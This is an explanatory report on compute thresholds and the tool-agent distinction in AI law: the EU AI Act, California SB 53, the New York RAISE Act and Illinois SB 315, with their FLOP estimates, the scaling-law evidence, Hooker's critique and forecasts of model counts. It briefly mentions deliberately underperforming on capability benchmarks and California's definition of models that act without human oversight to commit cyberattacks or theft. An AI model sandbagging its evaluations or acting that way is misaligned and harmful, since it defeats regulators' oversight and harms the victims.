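# Compute thresholds and the tool-agent distinction as triggers for AI regulation, and how long they last

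## What are these triggers, and which laws use them?

Laws can use compute thresholds and the distinction between tools and agents to define which artificial intelligence (AI) they cover. Both are regulatory triggers, meaning tests that decide whether a legal duty applies, but not how demanding it is. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, and a developer who uses more than that amount to train a model takes on legal duties that other developers do not have. The distinction between tools and agents separates software that gives a person information or advice from software that acts on the person's behalf.

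Triggers usually rest on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about. For example, a country may want drivers with failing eyesight to take a medical test. Nobody can tell whose eyesight is failing without testing everyone, so the law requires the test from the age of 70. Age is on every licence, so it is easy to check and hard to dispute in court. But the rule is over-inclusive, because a driver of 75 with perfect sight must take the test, and under-inclusive, because a driver of 50 who can barely read a road sign need not. Lowering the age to 50 would catch the second driver but also require many more people with good sight to take the test.

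Lawmakers care about what the most advanced AI models can do and what harm could follow, and they usually use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission still uses it because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily.

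### Counting the computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. These laws use FLOP as a total count of operations, while chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for a speed, FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI training, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre. One H100 at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model.

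Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer spends on training a model, and it is "cumulative" when it adds several stages of training together. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model uses roughly two to process the token, and the training software uses about four more to work backwards and find how each parameter should change. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N is the number of active parameters.

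Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the published estimate implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The short formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a text, which grows with the length of the text. Only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, so the omission has little effect. On either figure, the model is well above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26.

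Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved in practice. The European Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may choose either method so long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Near the threshold, that margin can matter, because a developer could estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that actually used 1.17 × 10^25.

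### The laws and their numbers

The 10^26 threshold entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order's reporting requirements applied to models above that threshold, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since written the same number into their statutes.

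California was the earliest of them. Its Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes after the first training run.

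California's law also has an entity-based trigger, which depends on the company instead of the model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

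New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act at first covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version drops the cost test and follows California on which models it covers. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk notes that the heaviest duties again fall on large developers.

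Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its law also requires a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which no earlier American law had required of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever the developer is based. The same firm currently counts only a handful of models above 10^26.

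The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets one compute threshold in its text, and the Commission's guidelines give a lower one.

| Instrument | Number | Legal effect | Status in October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates that the basic duties apply: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
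| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption that the stricter duties apply: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates; number unchanged | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | McDermott, for the number |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 | AGORA, for the number and duties |
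| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Disclosures, published risk documents, incident reports | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Greenberg Traurig |

The thresholds have different legal effects. In California, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so whether a foundation model qualifies depends on whether it is above that figure, regardless of how capable it is. The legislature acknowledges this weakness in its findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy, stating that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The European figure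 of 10^25 creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below it. The figure of 10^23 is weaker still, because it is only the Commission's reading of a definition that contains no number.

### The lower European line and its exception

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily check a model against this definition, so the European Commission supplies an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and a recital in the Act's explanatory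 preamble treats models of at least that size as general. The Commission's eight reference models, all of roughly that size, were trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A model can pass both parts of this test and still not be a general-purpose AI model if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It produces text and was trained with ten times the necessary compute, but the duties do not apply if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs from a prompt. A chess program or a weather model fails the test itself because it has no language, image or video output of the relevant kind.

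Conversely, a model below 10^23 is a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks. In both cases the statutory definition overrides the compute threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### How the European presumption works

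The stricter tier is for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", here called systemic-risk models. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent capability or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The law presumes, without requiring proof, that a model above the 10^25 threshold has such capabilities. The same article lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law.

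The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main training run starts, because they plan large runs and reserve the hardware well in advance. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep tracking the total throughout the model's development. Under *Recital 111*, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. For a company that modifies somebody else's model, the Commission's guidelines set a separate threshold of one third of the original model's compute.

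The provider, meaning the company that places the model on the European market, must notify the European Commission without delay. *Article 52* allows at most two weeks from when the model meets the requirement, or from when it becomes known that it will. A notification can therefore be due during training or before it begins. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may itself designate the model and fine the provider.

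The provider may attach arguments to its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite its training compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and benchmark results, or forecasts of them, are the obvious evidence. On the European Commission's reading, a dangerous model with good safeguards is still a systemic-risk model, and the safeguards count only towards meeting the duties that follow. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the stricter tier when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

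The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. It judges a rebuttal by comparing the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises while the compute threshold stays the same. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case for exemption when few models had used more compute, but such a model has a stronger case as the frontier advances. Rebuttal can therefore correct some over-inclusion, but only one model at a time and at the provider's expense.

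The Commission may designate a model for the stricter tier even if its training compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and its reach, with 10,000 business users as one marker of reach. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

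Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, although those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Tools and agents

Tool AI returns information or proposals and leaves the action to a person. A program that marks a suspicious shadow on a scan is tool AI if a doctor then decides what to do, and so is a chatbot that drafts a letter for its user to send. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings with limited human approval. An agent asked to settle a disputed invoice might search its user's mail, write to the supplier, read the reply and make the payment.

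The same trained model can serve as a tool or as an agent. Much of the difference lies in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A compute threshold does not capture this difference, since connecting a model to a bank account adds nothing to its training compute. The European Commission's AI Act help desk describes an agent as something that receives input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. The help desk adds that people use the term inconsistently and that the boundary between agents and other kinds of AI is blurred and still changing.

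Few laws name the tool-agent distinction. The AI Act neither defines AI agents nor gives them a separate category, and the Commission holds that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. Laws usually address the distinction through other terms, such as autonomy, intended purpose and human oversight. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", which covers both systems that only give advice and systems that act. Its rules for high-risk systems depend largely on the provider's intended purpose, such as law enforcement or border control, and require human oversight. Autonomy and access to tools are also among the criteria for designating models for the stricter tier, so a model below the 10^25 threshold could be designated partly because it is suited to use as an agent.

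California's statute comes closer to naming agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's copy, includes a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But the definition covers only frontier models, so an agent that did the same things using a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside it.

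## Why was training compute chosen, and how well does it predict capability?

Some duties that lawmakers might place on developers of the most capable models, such as protecting a model from theft, matter during training. At that stage, nobody can fully test what the finished model will do, and training compute is one of the few relevant facts available. Two papers make the case for using it: Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. Each lists six useful properties of training compute, and the lists are nearly the same.

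### What compute offers a regulator

Training compute is useful to regulators mainly because models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so failures do more harm. If these relationships hold, a regulator can use compute to focus on the models most likely to cause serious harm.

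Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they plan large runs in advance. A regulator can therefore use it to require strong cybersecurity from the first day of training. A capability test could not trigger the requirement that early, because it can only be run on a model that already exists.

Outsiders can check the figure too. Cloud companies already bill their customers by chip-hours, and a regulator can use these to estimate total operations without seeing the model's design or training data. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But they note that the AI Act does not clearly entitle regulators to the cloud companies' records, so regulators in Europe may not be able to do some of this checking.

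A compute threshold is difficult to evade because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will get a weaker model if the algorithms stay the same. A benchmark (a standard test of ability) is easier to manipulate, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test and keep the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler do not count better algorithms as evasion, because they are ordinary technical progress, but they still leave the regulator with a more capable model below the threshold, much as evasion would.

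Finally, training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume a low rental price for chips and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model, so a high threshold spares them without a separate exemption, though this protection weakens as chips become cheaper.

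### Why both papers call it a first filter

Heim and Koessler call the compute threshold an "initial filter", and the Institute for Law and AI's article calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Both papers recommend using compute to select models for closer examination, not to settle how a developer must treat them, because measures that are easy to apply tend to predict risk poorly, and those that predict it better are slow, expensive and open to dispute.

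Heim and Koessler therefore argue that stricter duties should be based on better measures. When a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer should face duties such as notification, testing and a risk assessment. The results should then determine which protective measures the developer must keep in place. A regulator may demand some precautions at the start, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

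Other regulators already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the risk further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, even though some of these platforms may turn out to be harmless.

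Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act is mostly consistent with this principle, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must test it and may contest its classification. The duties to reduce risk and secure the model fit the principle less well, because they follow from the classification rather than from test results. Heim and Koessler hoped that the codes of practice under the Act would vary those duties according to test results.

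### Compute and prediction error

The best evidence for compute concerns a model's prediction error, which researchers call loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(actual token)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave each token in the text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0. At 1 in 10, the loss would be about 2.3.

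Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a relation researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart by the research organisation Epoch AI that plots 231 language models by loss, compute and publication date. Models trained with more compute had clearly lower loss, but some of the improvement reflects better algorithms, since the models come from different years.

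Scaling laws mainly describe pre-training, the first large run on general text. For this reason, Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training towards a threshold, and they note that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. The European threshold also counts the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. For a model like R1, the evidence from scaling laws covers only about four fifths of the compute that the European threshold counts.

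Under a typical scaling law, loss also falls smoothly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same share of the remaining avoidable loss, with no sudden change at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A regulator can infer that a model trained with ten times the compute will probably predict text better, but not that danger begins at a particular amount of compute.

### From prediction error to tasks and risks

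Regulators care about what a model can do, such as writing working malware, and compute predicts this less well. Erben and colleagues find only a weak correlation between compute and performance averaged over many tasks, though one strong enough to help forecast benchmark results. They do not consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on a single task. This is a problem for regulators because many of the dangers they have in mind depend on a single ability.

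Results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, show that training compute and capability can be only loosely connected. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of its questions correctly. Researchers then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on good synthetic examples, which raised its score from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. Such small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects, so compute may be a better guide to general ability than to any one skill.

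Abilities can also appear abruptly. The Institute for Law and AI's article gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think that such jumps come from the way tests are scored, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a sum counts as correct only when all ten digits are right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will succeed about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95% it will succeed 60% of the time.

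The article replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, a regulator cannot use a smooth curve of loss to predict the amount of compute at which a harmful ability will appear.

Heim and Koessler point out that risk depends not only on capability but also on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. Compute is linked to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, and each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows why Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

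Some dangerous models need very little compute. The Institute for Law and AI's article describes MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for new medicines. Researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for highly poisonous compounds, and in less than six hours it produced tens of thousands, including some known chemical agents. A threshold near 10^25 would not cover such a tool.

### Hooker's objection

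Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that a hard-coded number makes sense only if regulators know how compute relates to risk and that relationship stays fairly stable. She thinks neither condition holds.

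She gives several reasons why the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Developers can clean their training data so that a model learns as much from less data, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A new architecture, or basic network design, can also change how much a developer gains from extra compute, as the transformer did for language models.

Her evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Over about two years, the best daily score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%.

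These comparisons show rapid progress in small models, but they exaggerate the case against compute thresholds because they count parameters and leave out training tokens, which also determine compute. A model with one twentieth as many parameters as another, trained on ten times as much text, uses half as much compute. Leaderboard scores may also rise because the training data includes test questions.

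Hooker's criticism of how the numbers were chosen is stronger. None of the policies explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but researchers have observed both effects far below either threshold. In mid-2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The thresholds therefore reflected a belief about future models, and Hooker worries that governments with few technical staff will neglect harm from existing ones.

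President Biden's executive order also had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that the model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data, even if the model still had worrying biological abilities.

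Her remaining complaints are about FLOP as a unit. Two models trained with the same compute get the same treatment even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to do equally well in each, so a single threshold puts it at a disadvantage. And in 2024 the rules did not make clear how to count the compute of a system made of several models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how to estimate compute, which partly addresses this last complaint in Europe.

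Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released, combined with an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, makes similar proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticism and calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

### The reply

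Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and that thresholds will need updating. Their answer is that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. A first filter does not have to measure risk accurately. It has to sort models better than the other measures that a regulator could use before training begins. They rank the candidates roughly as follows, by their own judgement:

| Measure | Known before training? | Link with risk | Ease of measuring | Difficulty of evading | Outsiders can check it |
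|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Medium | High | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Architecture and training algorithm | Yes | Low | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | Yes | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Capability tests | No | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |

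A developer can change the number of parameters substantially without changing what the model can do, and there is no standard measure of data quality. Estimates of risk are directly relevant, but there is little past experience to base them on. Compute is the remaining option, although this ranking of the options is only a first attempt.

The reply works well against over-inclusion. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to test it and may then be released from further duties. But the reply does not address under-inclusion, because a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage. The AI Act partly covers this gap by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP. California's definition of a frontier model has no such provision.

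Defenders of compute thresholds therefore also need to show that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they will. It concedes that small models sometimes beat large ones, but points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. However, its evidence dates from when GPT-4 was a current model.

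By 2025, Erben and colleagues thought that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, partly because developers had learned to get better answers by using more computation after training. They still considered compute the best proxy available before deployment. Heim co-wrote that study, so it is not an independent endorsement of his earlier paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for governing AI through compute, had already acknowledged that the promise of this approach depends largely on empirical factors that could change.

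### Two purposes for one number

Even if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, smaller models may acquire them later. Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator may want to find the few most advanced models of the day, because they may have abilities nobody has seen before. Or it may want to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous regardless of how it ranks against other models. Erben and colleagues list the choice between these purposes as an open question for the EU.

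At first, a single compute threshold may identify the most advanced models and also cover every model with a given dangerous ability. For example, if the ability takes 10^25 operations to produce and only the three largest models were trained with that much compute, a threshold of 10^25 does both.

Some years later, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for the same ability to 10^24 operations. Model A, the most advanced, used 10^27, model B used 3 × 10^25 and model C used 3 × 10^24. All three have the dangerous ability.

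| Threshold | Models above it | Picks out only the most advanced? | Catches every model with the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A, B and C | No | Yes |
| 10^25 | A and B | No | No |
| 10^26 | A | Yes | No |

The original threshold no longer separates the most advanced model from the rest, nor does it cover all the dangerous ones. Raising it to 10^26 would isolate the most advanced model but exclude two dangerous ones, while lowering it to 10^24 would include all three without distinguishing the most advanced.

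The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming less useful for identifying the most advanced models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a few models that had probably crossed it, so it did identify the frontier then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, far too many to count as the few most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the top 10 to 20 models and raising the threshold to 10^26. That suits a regulator looking for new abilities, but models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer face the presumption of systemic risk, even though they would be just as capable as before.

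The distinction also explains part of the disagreement between Hooker and her critics. Her examples of strong small models show that a fixed threshold cannot keep catching every model of a given ability. Transformer's article defends thresholds as a way to identify frontier models, and Hooker's proposed threshold, which adjusts to each year's models, would also do this. They still disagree about whether regulators should focus so much on the frontier while models already in use cause harm.

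The AI Act does not make clear whether its compute threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should move with the frontier. But it also gives "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for the Commission to update the threshold. Such improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator who wanted to keep catching that capability would have to lower the threshold.

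## How fast does a fixed number go out of date, and in which direction?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more compute for each new generation of models, so more and more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They also find better training methods, so the models that stay below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

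### Training runs keep growing

Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. For frontier language models, Epoch AI finds growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At fivefold a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold that only the largest model exceeds today would by then be a tenth of the size of the largest run.

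Two well-known models fit this trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year.

Developers have achieved this growth with faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. The three contributed about equally between 2018 and 2024, although the number of chips has recently mattered most. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs for much longer. Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening and developers did not make up the difference with more chips, annual growth would fall from fivefold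 to between three- and fourfold.

Growth is also less smooth than an average suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the release added to doubts within AI companies about whether larger pre-training runs were still worth the money. The companies have still kept buying chips. Epoch AI expects the total computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, but the companies also use that capacity to serve users and run research experiments, so the total does not show how large any single training run will be.

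### The same ability takes less compute

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the most common estimate, that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, the source of the chart of 231 language models described earlier. "Capability" here therefore means low prediction error after pre-training, so the estimate excludes gains from fine-tuning a model or giving it tools.

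Other estimates of the general fall in compute needed for a given performance vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) gave a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year for existing estimates. A higher estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still, at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once a leading model has shown it. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the ability is achievable and may be able to train on the leading model's outputs. This kind of progress matters most to a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous ability will spread to models trained with less compute.

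The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. If an ability takes C₀ operations today and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C = C₀ / g^t

Suppose an ability required 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The table shows how much compute it would require three years later, and how long it would take for that requirement to fall to 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models.

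| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Above 10^25? | Above 10^23? | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | No | Yes | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | No | Yes | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | No | No | 2.6 years |

If the compute needed for this ability fell threefold a year, a new model with the ability would be far below the systemic-risk threshold in 2026, and the law would no longer presume that its developer owed the stricter duties. The developer would probably still owe the basic ones, such as technical documentation. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the model would be below both European figures, and either set of duties would apply only under the exceptions described earlier. At 16-fold a year, the lowest rate for catch-up progress, 10^23 FLOP would be enough after 20 months.

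The training run would also become much cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that rate, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 would cost about $260,000, even if chips became no cheaper. After three years of such progress, universities and small companies could afford to train a model with an ability that only a few large companies' models had in 2023.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer who stays just below 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023. That is about 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

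This smooth curve is a simplification. Erben and colleagues note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, and that measuring them at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive. The compute needed for a single ability can also fall much faster than the compute needed for general ability, as the school mathematics scores described earlier show. The table is therefore more useful for showing how much depends on the rate than for predicting when a particular model will become dangerous.

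Regulators would find it hard to slow this progress by restricting compute. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible amount. Even if the law had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or to eight H100 chips, they could still have developed about half of the 36.

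These figures probably understate the compute the research needed, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The compute used in such experiments has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, so limits might have more effect in future. But current thresholds do not limit research, and a developer of a large model can use an improvement that someone else found using a few chips.

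### How many models exceed the thresholds?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how much training compute developers will use each year and how they will divide it between larger and smaller models. They set the largest model of 2024 at the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a check, they compared their method's count of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, which was 23, with the 24 that Epoch AI had found.

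The median forecast for the number of models above the European threshold of 10^25 roughly doubles to 45 by the end of 2025, then rises to 77 in 2026, 117 in 2027 and 165 in 2028. The percentage growth slows, but the number of models added rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. The 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306. For the American threshold of 10^26, the median for the same date is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. Raising the European threshold tenfold would therefore reduce the 2028 count by only about half.

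Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed it. The figure of 165 for the fixed threshold is a running total of all models above 10^25, including old ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. Counting only new models, the fixed threshold still covers about three times as many in 2028. The relative threshold rises as training runs grow, so its count is steadier and depends mainly on how many developers stay close to the leader.

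Epoch AI's researchers forecast the compute of the largest training run by estimating how much the largest computing cluster will cost, how much computation each dollar will buy and how long the run will last. They then assume that the compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The researchers first assumed about $300 billion, but reduced the figure because the training runs would have needed an implausible amount of electricity.

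Epoch AI forecasts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its forecast reaches 80 models roughly a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's. A relative threshold will not necessarily cover a steady number of models either. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2030 ranges from 3 to 56, depending on how many companies can afford to compete.

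Erben and colleagues made the least precise projection, for models above 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates run from 25 to 2,007 models, the lowest and highest points across all three dates rather than the interval for any one date. The upper figure is hard to believe, because Epoch AI expected developers to release fewer than 100 notable models of any size in 2025, and Kumar and Manning's upper figure for the end of 2026 is 119. The projection is better evidence of uncertainty than of a large increase in regulated models.

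| Source | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
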